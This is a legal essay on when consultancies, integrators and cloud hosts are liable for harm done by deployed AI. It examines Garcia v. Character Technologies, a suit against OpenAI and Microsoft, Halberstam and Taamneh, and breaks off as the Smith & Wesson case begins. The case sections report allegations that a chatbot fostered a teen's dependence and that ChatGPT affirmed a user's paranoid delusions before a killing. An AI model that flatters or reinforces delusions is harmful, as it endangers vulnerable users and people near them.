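# Liability of Advisers, Integrators and Infrastructure Providers for Harm Caused by Deployed AI

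## The parties between an AI developer and the person harmed

When an AI system harms someone, a court may have to decide which of the companies behind it must pay. The obvious candidates are the developer, which trained the underlying model, and the deployer, which used the system on its customers, its staff or the public. Other firms are usually involved between the two. An adviser, typically a management consultancy, recommends whether and how a client should use AI. An integrator adapts a model and connects it to the deployer's data, software and procedures. An infrastructure provider supplies computing power, hosting or access to models. It is much less clear when these intermediaries are liable to the victim.

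Terms vary between sources. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer of a system its "provider", while *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm that adapts the model (the integrator).

### Advisers, integrators and hosts in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced multi-year partnerships with four consultancies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group will help a client's leaders decide where to start, redesign how the organisation operates and get AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) into daily use, which is advisers' work. Accenture and Capgemini will advise clients and also connect OpenAI's agent platform to clients' own systems, which makes them integrators as well. The line between adviser and integrator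 is blurry even for McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group, since both have technical arms that build things. All four are setting up teams with OpenAI certification, so a client that asks one of them about AI is asking a firm that has already invested in one supplier's products.

Developers have also moved into integration. In May, OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion. Its engineers work inside the customer's organisation. They identify where AI would be most valuable, choose a few workflows with the customer's managers, then design, build and test a system and connect it to the customer's data, tools and controls. OpenAI owns most of the company and controls it, and McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company are among the investors. After a July purchase, the company had hundreds of these engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire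 Northslope* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a venture with Blackstone and other Wall Street firms. The venture launched in July and bought a consultancy soon after, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*.

Amazon is the plainest example of an infrastructure provider. Since September 2026, customers of its Bedrock service have been able to run OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra there, and the service also offers models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon itself. Amazon did not train Astra and does not choose what customers do with it, but it supplies the access controls, content filters and logging. It also sells a ready-made environment for building agents on OpenAI's models, which gives every agent its own identity and logs each action (Amazon, 2026). Hosting of this kind begins to look a little like integration.

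One company can fill several of these roles at once. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, divide the AI industry into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, and put Google in four of them: it rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and runs its own applications. (None of the seven stages is a consultancy, perhaps a sign of how little attention advisers have had.) Google also hosts other developers' models, including Claude, according to Google Cloud's *Use partner models*. It has formed a group with Accenture that will have about 1,000 engineers working inside client companies, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud and Accenture launch new business group*. Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to regulate each role, whoever fills it, and the same approach helps with liability. If a hospital runs Claude on Google's cloud, Google is a host.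 If Google's engineers install Google's own model there, Google is developer, integrator and host, and a court would have to examine its conduct in each role.

Each firm also knows something that the others do not. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' limits and common failures but not how customers will use the models. Deployers understand the use and what is at stake if the system fails, but may never learn how the model tends to fail. Integrators are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, though this is truer of a local software shop than of Accenture. These gaps in knowledge exist partly because firms keep information confidential, and partly because some faults appear only when one firm's component interacts with another's.

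A firm's ability to fix a fault depends on how the parties built the system. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes between systems an organisation builds itself, systems it builds on another company's API (a connection through which its software sends requests to a model held elsewhere), and systems a supplier builds to order. A firm that finds a fault in a model behind an API generally needs the supplier to fix it.

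### The benefits agency

In a hypothetical case, a state benefits agency wants to spend less on invalid claims. It hires a consultancy, which recommends automated claims checking and proposes a savings target, and the agency adopts both. An integrator builds a claims-checking agent on a developer's model, connects it to the case files and gives it the power to stop payments. A cloud company runs the agent. The agent wrongly cuts off 1,000 people. Most of them lose money, fall behind on rent and build up debts. A few stop buying medicine and end up in hospital.

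The agency is the deployer, and the victims would turn to it first. An appeal may restore their payments. But American state agencies are often immune from suits for damages, so anyone who wants compensation for an eviction or a hospital stay has good reason to consider suing the four companies.

Much would then depend on whether the consultancy's own analysis showed that the agency could meet the target only by stopping valid claims, and whether the integrator tested the agent on old cases with known answers. It would also matter whether anyone had complained to the cloud company and whether the developer's documentation warned against this sort of use.

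### Five legal routes

Negligence is the most general route. The victim must prove that the company owed a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm for which courts award damages. According to an article in Lawfare, a website on law and security, a company owes this duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, and the duty does not come from any contract, so the 1,000 claimants need not have dealt with the integrator. The duty mainly covers injury and damage to property, and American courts usually refuse negligence claims for lost money alone. The claimant who went to hospital therefore has a better case than the one who fell behind on rent, though the same error harmed both.

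Some scholars want to loosen that limit. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that developers' duty of care should extend to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This seems unlikely to help the claimants, because an agent that misreads a case file is more like a careless clerk than a fraudster. He also proposes letting the victim go before a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. That might help more, because the victim otherwise has to find the fault in some company's testing, monitoring or safeguards, and the companies hold the records.

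English law takes a similar approach. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that publishes legal statements on new technology, concluded that negligence would be the main basis for a claim where the victim has no contract to rely on. According to SCL's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), firms that build narrow, task-specific applications may often owe a duty of care, while developers of general-purpose models are less exposed when someone else puts the model to an unforeseeable use. In the benefits case, this suggests that the integrator is more exposed than the developer. The Taskforce also thinks that professionals may be liable for using unsuitable AI tools or failing to check them properly. A consultancy's client could rely on that view, but someone with no relationship to the consultancy would still have to show that it owed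 them a duty.

Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes product liability as a mixture of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and contract law that provides remedies for injury or property damage from defective products. The victim must prove that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective when it left the defendant's hands, and that the defect caused the injury. Under strict product liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. But the consultancy sold advice, which is a service, and American courts have not settled whether custom software counts as a product. In England, according to the Taskforce, strict liability generally applies only when the AI comes inside a physical object. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, extends strict liability to the makers of software and defective components,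 as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. However, the directive does not compensate for a missed payment on its own.

Secondary liability means responsibility for helping or inducing a wrong that someone else commits. Its best-known form is aiding and abetting, where the victim must prove that another party committed a wrong, that the defendant knew about it, and that the defendant gave substantial assistance. A mother in Florida brought a claim of this kind against Google over a chatbot operated by a separate company, Character.AI. In the benefits agency example, the first element is hard to prove because an honest mistake by the agency may not be a wrong that anyone can abet. The claim against the consultancy becomes much stronger if the agency carried on after learning that the agent was stopping valid claims, and the consultancy knew and kept pushing the target.

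A public nuisance claim requires that the defendant contributed to an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Governments usually bring these claims, and they often ask for money to clean up the problem. A private person can sue only for an injury different in kind from everyone else's. Some of the current suits against OpenAI call ChatGPT a "dangerous public nuisance", according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The theory looks strained for 1,000 people in one state, since each has lost a personal entitlement. It would look less strained if the consultancy had sold the same target to agencies across the country and whole towns had felt the effects.

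The last route is breach of a statute. The victim must show that the statute covers this defendant, that the defendant broke it, and either that the statute allows private suits or that a court will treat the breach as evidence of negligence. The EU's AI Act classes systems that decide who receives public benefits as high-risk, and a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system, as an integrator might, takes on the provider's obligations. However, regulators enforce the Act through fines, which do not go to the victim, and its main rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. In the United States, the main federal law specific to AI deals with non-consensual intimate images, so it does not help someone who has lost a benefit.

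### What contracts change

The companies in the chain will have divided much of the risk among themselves before anything goes wrong. The Taskforce expects that companies in England will still do this mainly by contract, using warranties, limits on liability and indemnities (promises to cover another party's legal losses).

Suppose the contract between the integrator and the agency limits the integrator's liability to the fee it received. That limit binds the agency but not the 1,000 claimants, who signed nothing and can sue the integrator for their whole loss if they can establish liability by one of the five routes. The integrator may then turn to an indemnity from the agency or the developer, but it can recover no more than that party can pay. Victims who are also customers may have accepted limits on suing when they accepted a chatbot's terms of service.

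In the nineteenth century, a person injured by a product could generally sue only if they had a contract with the seller. As another Lawfare article recounts, *MacPherson v. Buick*, decided in New York in 1916, dismantled that rule. The facts resemble those of an AI supply chain. A wooden wheel collapsed on a car that MacPherson had bought from a dealer. Buick had not made the wheel, but a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect, and the court held Buick liable even though it had no contract with MacPherson.

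### How much a ruling proves

Hardly any of this has been fully tested against an AI intermediary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it is unclear whether existing liability law suits AI, because harms are hard to trace and responsibility is spread over many actors. Most of the evidence is early rulings and settlements, which need careful reading.

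A company sued in the United States will usually begin with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would add up to a valid claim. If the judge denies the motion, as in the 2025 Character.AI ruling, the case goes on, but this establishes only that the legal theory is possible. Granting the motion is more definite, because it means the plaintiff would lose even if every allegation were proved. But that result may depend on what one complaint left out, and the plaintiff may get a chance to redraft it. Either way, a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, while an appeal court's ruling binds those within its territory.

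Settlements are harder to interpret because the company pays, normally without admitting anything, and no court decides who was right. Suppose a cloud company faces a 5% chance of losing a $1 billion case. Its expected loss is 0.05 × $1 billion, or $50 million, so it makes sense to settle for that amount even though it would probably win. A consultancy with an even chance of losing a $100 million case has the same expected loss. An outsider who sees two $50 million settlements can't tell which company was more likely to lose. Legal fees and bad publicity raise the amount each company would pay to settle.

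Before a final judgment, the parties exchange documents and question witnesses, and a judge or jury decides what the defendant knew and what its conduct caused. An appeal court can still overturn the judgment. If the court upholds it, the judgment settles the facts between those parties, and the court's reasoning becomes law for later cases.

### Four views

People who have thought about intermediaries tend towards one of four positions.

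- Companies that knowingly help someone else commit a wrong are already liable under existing law, and AI changes nothing essential.
- Companies that sell general services on the same terms to everyone are not responsible for what their customers do with them.
- Intermediaries should have a duty to check their customers and refuse the dangerous ones, because they can sometimes prevent a harm more cheaply than anyone else.
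- The law should settle in advance who pays instead of examining each helper's conduct, either by making the developer alone pay or by letting the victim collect the whole loss from any responsible firm in the chain.

People disagree about how much an adviser must know to be liable. Hardly anyone would defend a consultancy that knew a benefits agency's AI agent was stopping valid claims and urged the agency on. The dispute is about a consultancy that knew only that savings targets like the agency's tend to produce wrongful refusals. People also disagree about whether a cloud company gives the agency "substantial" help by selling it what it sells to everybody. Some of the disagreement is factual, including whether the cloud company could have noticed the errors without reading confidential case files, and whether it could have stopped the agent without shutting down the agency's other work.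 There is also disagreement about how firms would respond if courts made them pay. The integrator might test its next agent on old cases before deploying it, but it might also buy more insurance, demand a better indemnity, or stop working for benefits agencies.

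## The view that companies that knowingly help are already liable

Lawyers for the families in the chatbot cases mostly argue that they need no new law. Two groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, brought the Florida suit over Character.AI and several later suits against OpenAI. In a memorandum for what became the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they describe their work as applying traditional product liability concepts to technology companies.

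Courts have long held people liable for wrongs they knowingly helped someone else commit, and proponents of this view apply the same rule to intermediaries. They argue that if a company knows its customer is putting people in danger and gives that customer substantial help, it shouldn't matter whether the help is money, a cloud contract or a consultant's advice.

This position is attractive partly because it is narrow. A judge only has to decide what one company knew and did, not what cloud companies or consultancies in general owe to strangers. A firm that sells an ordinary service in good faith faces little risk of liability, and no legislature has to act first. But the same lawyers concede that there are very few appeal rulings on chatbots, so for now the argument depends on analogies with older cases, mostly about criminals and their banks.

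### The three elements

American courts often start from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law. Under section 876(b), a person is liable for harm that someone else causes if they know that the other's conduct is a breach of duty and substantially assist or encourage it.

If the benefits agency knowingly goes on stopping valid claims, a consultancy that has read its error reports knows about the wrong. A consultancy that merely suspects its savings target was too ambitious does not. The word "encourage" is important here, because encouragement may be all that an adviser supplies. (Plaintiffs made a similar argument against McKinsey over its advice to opioid makers.)

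Under the Institute's commentary, the help must also be a substantial factor in causing the wrong. In *Concord General Mutual Insurance Company v. Gritman*, a Vermont case about an outdoor fire that nobody had fully put out, the court drew on that commentary to list factors to weigh: the kind of act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, and the defendant's state of mind.

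Section 876 also has a less well-known clause, (c), which may matter more for integrators. It covers someone who substantially helps another party bring about a wrongful result and whose own conduct, taken separately, breaches a duty to the victim. It does not require the helper to know that the other party is in the wrong. An integrator that connected the claims-checking agent without testing it might fall under this clause even if it believed the agency was behaving well, provided a court agreed that it owed the claimants a duty to test.

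According to Business Law Today's *Civil Liability for Aiding and Abetting*, some courts list four elements for an aiding-and-abetting claim and others list five or six, so a claim based on the same facts could succeed in one state and fail in another.

### Halberstam v. Welch

The leading case is *Halberstam v. Welch*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided in 1983. The Supreme Court retold its facts in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about social media companies and terrorism.

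In December 1980 Bernard Welch, a serial burglar, killed Michael Halberstam while breaking into Halberstam's home. Halberstam's estate sued Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, who was not at the scene and may not have known about the killing. She had lived with Welch for five years, during which the couple went from modest means to a fortune, although Welch had no job. He went out most evenings and came back with antiques, jewellery and precious metals, some of which he melted down in a furnace in their garage. Hamilton kept the books, recording payments from customers but none to suppliers. Buyers made their cheques out to her, and she falsified her tax returns as Welch told her to.

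In *Halberstam v. Welch*, Bernard Welch and Linda Hamilton had a combined income of more than $1 million a year by 1978, according to Whittemore's case brief. The trial court held Hamilton liable for Welch's killing of Michael Halberstam, and she appealed. The appeals court upheld the judgment in an opinion by Judge Wald.

The judges required a wrongful act that caused an injury, a defendant who was generally aware of playing a part in something illegal or tortious, and knowing and substantial assistance. To decide whether assistance is substantial, they used six factors:

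- the nature of the act
- the amount of help
- whether the defendant was present
- the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer
- the defendant's state of mind
- how long the help lasted

The judges also held that a helper can be liable for other wrongs that foreseeably result from the one they helped with. Hamilton knew that Welch was committing some sort of property crime, and violence is a foreseeable risk of property crime, so she was liable for the death.

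This decision helps plaintiffs in several ways. Hamilton was held liable although she took no part in the break-ins or the shooting. She did office work, but it helped turn stolen goods into usable money, which every thief needs. The judges inferred what she knew from what she saw. In the benefits case, if the consultancy knowingly helped the agency withhold money from people entitled to it, the rule on foreseeable harm could also make it liable for harm to claimants who stopped buying medicine.

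In 2016 Congress named *Halberstam* as the proper framework for suits against those who assist terrorists, so the case has official approval well beyond burglary. But Hamilton's liability was easier to establish in one respect, because Welch's whole business was crime and anyone who knew what the business was knew that it was wrong. The customers of a cloud company or an integrator nearly always run lawful businesses, some of which sometimes cause harm, so a provider can know what a customer does without knowing that it is breaking the law. The judges in *Halberstam* warned that courts should adapt their test as new kinds of cases arose.

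### What Garcia alleged about Google

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. He became dependent on it, mainly on characters from *Game of Thrones*, and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made and ran the app, along with its two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* on 21 May 2025.

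As the law requires at that stage, Conway took Garcia's account of Google's role as true:

- The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were Google engineers who developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words.
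- Google nevertheless encouraged the two men to stay and keep developing the technology. They left in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that the model underneath its product began life at Google.
- In May 2023 Google's cloud business began supplying Character with specialised AI chips, and received a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares) in exchange.
- In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Google agreed a $2.7 billion deal to license Character's model and rehired the founders.

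Google said it was an investor and a service provider and had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway let Garcia proceed against Google on two theories.

### Google as a supplier of parts

The component-part rule determines when the supplier of a part is liable for harm caused by the finished product. In Florida, a supplier is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating its part into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. A brake maker, for example, is liable for harm caused by a defective brake. It is not usually liable when a carmaker fits a sound brake to a car that is too heavy for it, unless the brake maker helped design the combination.

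Garcia first had to identify a component that Google had supplied. Conway thought it would not be enough if Character had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, because Google had made that technology public. An earlier Florida ruling had rejected a similar argument in a drug case, where the plaintiff claimed that a brand-name company had supplied a "part" to generic manufacturers because they copied its label. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology to the design of Character.AI, and Conway accepted that as a component.

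Next, Garcia had to show that Google substantially participated in integrating it. Conway relied on the cloud contract. Garcia alleged that Google's infrastructure was needed to build and maintain the product, and that without Google's chips Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". Conway contrasted this with a case about a company that designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The judge in that case found no substantial participation, because most parts have to work inside a finished product and suppliers naturally discuss them with the buyer.

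Garcia still had to identify a defect, and she pointed to the model's human-like manner, which allegedly led Sewell to treat its words as if a responsible person stood behind them.

The weak point is the cloud contract. Google may have supplied chips that the app needed to run, but that doesn't show that it helped build a model into the app, any more than supplying electricity would. The seat maker did more design work with its customer than Garcia alleged Google did in supplying the chips, and the seat maker still won. Garcia's stronger argument for integration was the claim that Google had contributed technology to the app's design, but the order contains little detail about that contribution.

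### Google as a knowing helper

Google argued in response to the aiding and abetting claim that nobody can aid and abet a product defect, because aiding and abetting requires knowledge and strict product liability does not. Conway disagreed, reasoning that even if a plaintiff does not have to prove that the manufacturer knew of the defect, the plaintiff can still prove that the helper did.

Florida law required Garcia to allege actual knowledge, so Google's failure to notice something obvious would not be enough, even if it was reckless. Courts there have repeatedly rejected customers' claims that were based on a bank ignoring red flags. But a plaintiff can prove actual knowledge with circumstantial evidence. In a Ponzi scheme case, an appeals court held that knowledge was plausible because Wells Fargo's own fraud investigator had looked into the fraudster's accounts and quickly noticed something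 unusual.

Conway thought Google's position was similar. Its researchers had studied the dangers its models posed to users, and internal reports had allegedly revealed defects in LaMDA, the model on which Character had allegedly built its app. If all that was true, she wrote, one could plausibly infer that Google knew Character was distributing a defective product.

The comparison is imperfect because the Wells Fargo investigator examined the fraudster's own accounts, whereas Google's warnings from 2021 were about Google's model, before Character existed. A jury would also have to believe that the app had inherited the same faults and that somebody at Google realised it. That is quite possible, since Google then did business with the same two engineers.

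The inference also gives companies a reason not to investigate risks. Google's research into the dangers of its own model became the main evidence against the company, and a company that had done no such research would have been safer from this claim. Negligence law partly corrects for this, because a careless failure to investigate can itself breach a duty of care, but only if a court finds that the intermediary owed the victim that duty.

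On substantial assistance, Florida courts do not count generic, routine business services. Conway held that Google's services were different because only highly sophisticated customers could get them and because Google had catered to Character's specific needs. She contrasted them with the social media accounts in *Taamneh*, which were open to anyone. She listed the six *Halberstam* factors but didn't go through them one by one. Set out side by side, they look like this:

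| Factor | Hamilton | Google, as Garcia alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Burglary and the sale of stolen goods | Distributing a chatbot with a dangerous design |
| Amount of help | Bookkeeping and handling all the buyers' payments | Chips without which there would be no product |
| Presence | Not at the scene | No Google staff in the conversations, but Google's chips powered the model |
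| Relationship | Lived with Welch | Founders' former employer, then investor and supplier |
| State of mind | Knew of property crime and wanted it to succeed | Knew from its own research that such a model could mislead users |
| Duration | Up to five years | About nine months before the death |

The relationship factor sets Google apart from an ordinary host. Most cloud customers are not run by the provider's former engineers, using technology those engineers developed while employed there. The finding that Google tailored its services is less persuasive. Large cloud customers routinely negotiate their contracts and choose their own mix of chips, and if that counts as tailoring, most big AI companies receive tailored services.

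Conway also held that Character.AI is a product where the complaint concerns its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not where it concerns the ideas the chatbot expressed. The claim that Google supplied a component part depended on this holding. She further held that "Defendants" owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She did not explain how this applied to Google, which had not released the app. Google had objected that five of the eight claims against it lumped all the defendants together. Conway agreed that the complaint was no model of clarity, but allowed it to proceed.

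### Goldman's objections

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who blogs about internet cases, called the ruling extremely dangerous for the whole AI industry. He thinks the novelty of the technology confused the judge.

One of his objections is about what Google knew. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss cannot look at the defendant's evidence, so Conway could not consider what Google did to fix LaMDA after 2021 or what Character changed after its founders left. If people at Google believed that either company had dealt with the problem, Google did not know the app was defective, and the claim should fail at summary judgment, a later stage when a judge can decide a case on the evidence without a trial. Goldman expected that the evidence on tailored services might also look quite different by then.

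Goldman is right about this, but it is a weak criticism of the ruling. Garcia could not have known in 2025 what Google's engineers believed in 2023, because Google had the emails and test results. If courts required plaintiffs to prove a company's knowledge before they could see its documents, the claim would be useless in practice. Goldman's point is better read as a warning against citing *Garcia* as proof that Google was liable. Evidence of attempted fixes could also help either side. It would show that Google took the danger seriously, and the question would become whether its staff honestly thought the fixes had worked.

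His other main objection is about scale. As he reads the order, any developer that lets other companies build on its model could be strictly liable for whatever harm their products do. Developers would respond by closing their models to outsiders and offering only their own products, which would concentrate the industry further. If 10,000 firms build apps on one model, its developer cannot inspect them all, and under strict liability, choosing customers carefully would be no defence.

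The second route to liability, integration, should apply only to developers that work closely with the customer. The component-part rule requires a substantial part in building the product, and the seat maker's case suggests that a developer selling access on standard terms has not taken such a part in anyone's app. Under Conway, published technology also does not count as a component merely because someone used something similar.

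Goldman's worry is harder to answer when the plaintiff claims the model itself is defective. The defect that Garcia identified was the model's human-like manner, which nearly every chatbot has. If sounding human is a defect, developers would be exposed to liability wherever their models talk to vulnerable people. Courts could avoid this by defining the defect more precisely, for example as a failure to break character when a child talks about suicide. Customers could then test for the defect, and developers could fix it.

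His prediction about closed models has not come true so far. Since the ruling, developers have made it easier to build on their models, and OpenAI's are now available on Amazon's cloud. This is weak evidence, because one trial judge's ruling binds nobody else and companies may not have expected it to last. Makers of car parts have been subject to the component-part rule for decades without leaving the business. But a brake has far fewer uses than a language model, so a brake maker has a much better idea of what it is insuring against.

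Goldman also rejects the distinction between an app's design and its ideas. He argues that software is never a product and that the First Amendment protects design choices as expression. If an appeals court agreed with him, the component-part claim against Google would fail regardless of what Google knew. The aiding and abetting claim might survive, but only if Garcia could show that Character committed some other wrong.

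### How the case ended

No appeals court will decide these points in *Garcia*. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free speech organisation FIRE, explains. Garcia then settled with Character, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 reported by CNN's Clare Duffy. Duffy also reported that the defendants had settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The documents did not disclose the terms, according to the Associated Press (2026).

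Legal Newsline reported that Conway confirmed the dismissal in an order the same day. The parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether Google paid most of the money, some of it or none. The case never reached a jury that could weigh what Google's staff believed about Character.AI in 2023, or whether the cloud contract was evidence of substantial help. Lawyers can cite Conway's order in other cases, but other judges don't have to follow it. At most, plaintiffs can say that a federal judge found the theory plausible, on unusually good facts, and that Google settled rather than litigate the rest of the case.

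Character had meanwhile introduced parental controls and stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, JURIST also reported. Liability suits are supposed to produce changes like these, but Character ran the app and would have faced the lawsuit whether or not Google was a defendant.

### The suit against OpenAI and Microsoft

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their Connecticut home, and then killed himself. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT about his belief that people were plotting against him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco on 11 December 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025), the bank alleges that ChatGPT accepted and elaborated on Soelberg's delusions and told him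 that a blinking printer in his mother's office was a surveillance device. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

Unlike Sewell Setzer, Adams was not using the chatbot, so she had accepted no terms of service and had no chance to end the conversations.

The bank alleges that Microsoft approved a riskier ChatGPT model in 2024 despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety tests short (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI, Microsoft Sued Over Mother's Murder By Son* (Kang, 2025) describes Microsoft as a shareholder that approved an unsafe update. The reported claim concerns Microsoft's say over the release, not its role as one of the world's largest cloud companies.

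The claim against Microsoft is in some ways better than the one against Google. The alleged knowledge concerns the version of the product that Soelberg used, so there is no need to infer knowledge of a new model from knowledge of an old one. Approval is also a single act, which is easier to judge than a long commercial relationship. If Microsoft could have held back the release, its approval might well count as substantial assistance or encouragement.

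But Microsoft could have known that OpenAI cut its testing short without knowing that the product was defective, since a shortened test might have missed nothing. Microsoft could also argue that it had no real power to approve or block anything, and that a shareholder's consent did not cause the release. Even if Microsoft did know of dangers, they may not have been the relevant ones. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), federal judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to pause a separate suit that Soelberg's estate had filed against OpenAI. He did so partly because a company's liability for failing to warn depends on the specific risks it knew about, and the risk that a user will harm himself may differ from the risk that he will harm someone else. A plaintiff trying to prove Microsoft's knowledge could face the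 same distinction.

The Adams case has made little visible progress on these issues. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court grouped it with 11 other suits over ChatGPT, a move OpenAI had supported and First County Bank had opposed. He also stayed all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over. The stay covered challenges to the pleadings, through which Microsoft could ask a judge to dismiss the claim against it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* confirms that the cases are now proceeding together in San Francisco. In late 2026 the families were still trying to establish there whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

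No judge appears to have ruled on Microsoft's liability by early December 2026. Coordination may delay a ruling further, since the seven suits whose plaintiffs asked for it name only OpenAI companies and Altman, and their lawyers have no reason to spend time on Microsoft. The suit by Soelberg's estate may not lead to a ruling on Microsoft either, because the law firm Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) mentions the company as a defendant only in the suit by Adams's estate.

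Other suits against cloud, chip or hosting companies over harm done by AI seem to be rare, and neither of these two is about hosting alone. Google had employed the founders and allegedly supplied the technology, while Microsoft owned a stake in the developer and allegedly approved the release. A plaintiff who alleged only that a company rented out the computers would lack the facts that made both claims plausible.

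## The view that suppliers of general services are not responsible for their customers

Three recent Supreme Court decisions would make it hard to win a suit against a cloud company merely for renting out computers. In each case, the plaintiffs tried to hold a company liable for wrongs that other people had committed with its products or services, and all nine justices agreed that the plaintiffs should lose. Defenders of general suppliers rely heavily on these rulings to argue that a company selling the same service to everyone on the same terms should not be liable for what a customer does with it, even if it knows that some customers cause harm.

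### The case for protecting general suppliers

A cloud company charges a fraudster and a hospital the same price for an hour of computing, so it gains nothing extra when the fraud succeeds. The customer commits the wrong and remains liable for it. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, praises the latest of the three rulings for focusing liability on those most responsible for the harm.

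General suppliers also have trouble policing their customers. A cloud company would have to examine private data to find wrongdoers, and many customers, including hospitals and benefits agencies, would not accept this. Even if the company did examine the data, it might learn little, because a stopped benefit payment looks the same in the logs whether or not the claim was valid.

The most practical worry is that liability would lead suppliers to drop lawful customers. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $24,000 a year, and someone complains that the customer's AI system is injuring people. The cloud company thinks there is a 1% chance that the complaint is true, in which case it would face a $10 million judgment. Its expected loss is $100,000, more than four years of fees, so it drops the customer even though the complaint is probably false. The customer and everyone who relied on it lose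 service, and the cloud company bears none of those losses.

A predictable rule also has some value. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Reshapes Copyright Fight* (2026) that a clear test in copyright law helps both businesses and the users who depend on them.

Courts applied similar reasoning to hosting companies long before chatbots. In *Doe v. GTE Corp.* (2003), college athletes secretly filmed while undressing sued the company that hosted websites selling the videos. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for the host.

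### Twitter v. Taamneh

In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a New Year party in the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal law that lets Americans sue anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism. ISIS supporters had used the three companies' platforms to recruit and raise money. The family alleged that the companies knew this, removed too little ISIS material, and used recommendation algorithms that showed it to the people most likely to be interested.

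The Supreme Court accepted that the family had met two of the three elements that *Halberstam* requires by alleging that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some part in its activities. The claim failed on the third element, knowing and substantial assistance. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Court, treated knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, so that the less a defendant helped, the more the plaintiff must show about its state of mind. Here the help was slight, because the companies had built platforms that anyone could use, and their algorithms matched ISIS videos to viewers in the same way as they matched any other content. Nobody alleged that the gunman had used the platforms or that ISIS had planned the attack on them.

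The family mainly complained that the companies had failed to stop ISIS, and Thomas wrote that the law rarely treats a failure to act as aiding and abetting. Citing *Doe v. GTE*, he found that communications companies have no duty to cut off customers who use a service for illicit ends. He was also troubled that the family's theory would make the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere in the world.

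He left some exceptions open. A company might be liable if it provided routine services "in an unusual way", if it sold goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group amounted to helping with an attack, or if it deliberately promoted a particular group's material. The exception for dangerous goods could matter for AI. It would be an odd fit for a company that hosts a customer-service chatbot, but less odd for one that gave a known criminal group access to a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems.

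### Smith & Wesson v. Mexico

Mexico has one gun store, and its government says that up to 90% of the guns recovered at crime scenes there came from the United States. In 2021 the government sued seven American gun makers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers, refused to put controls on those dealers, and designed and marketed some guns to appeal to drug cartels.

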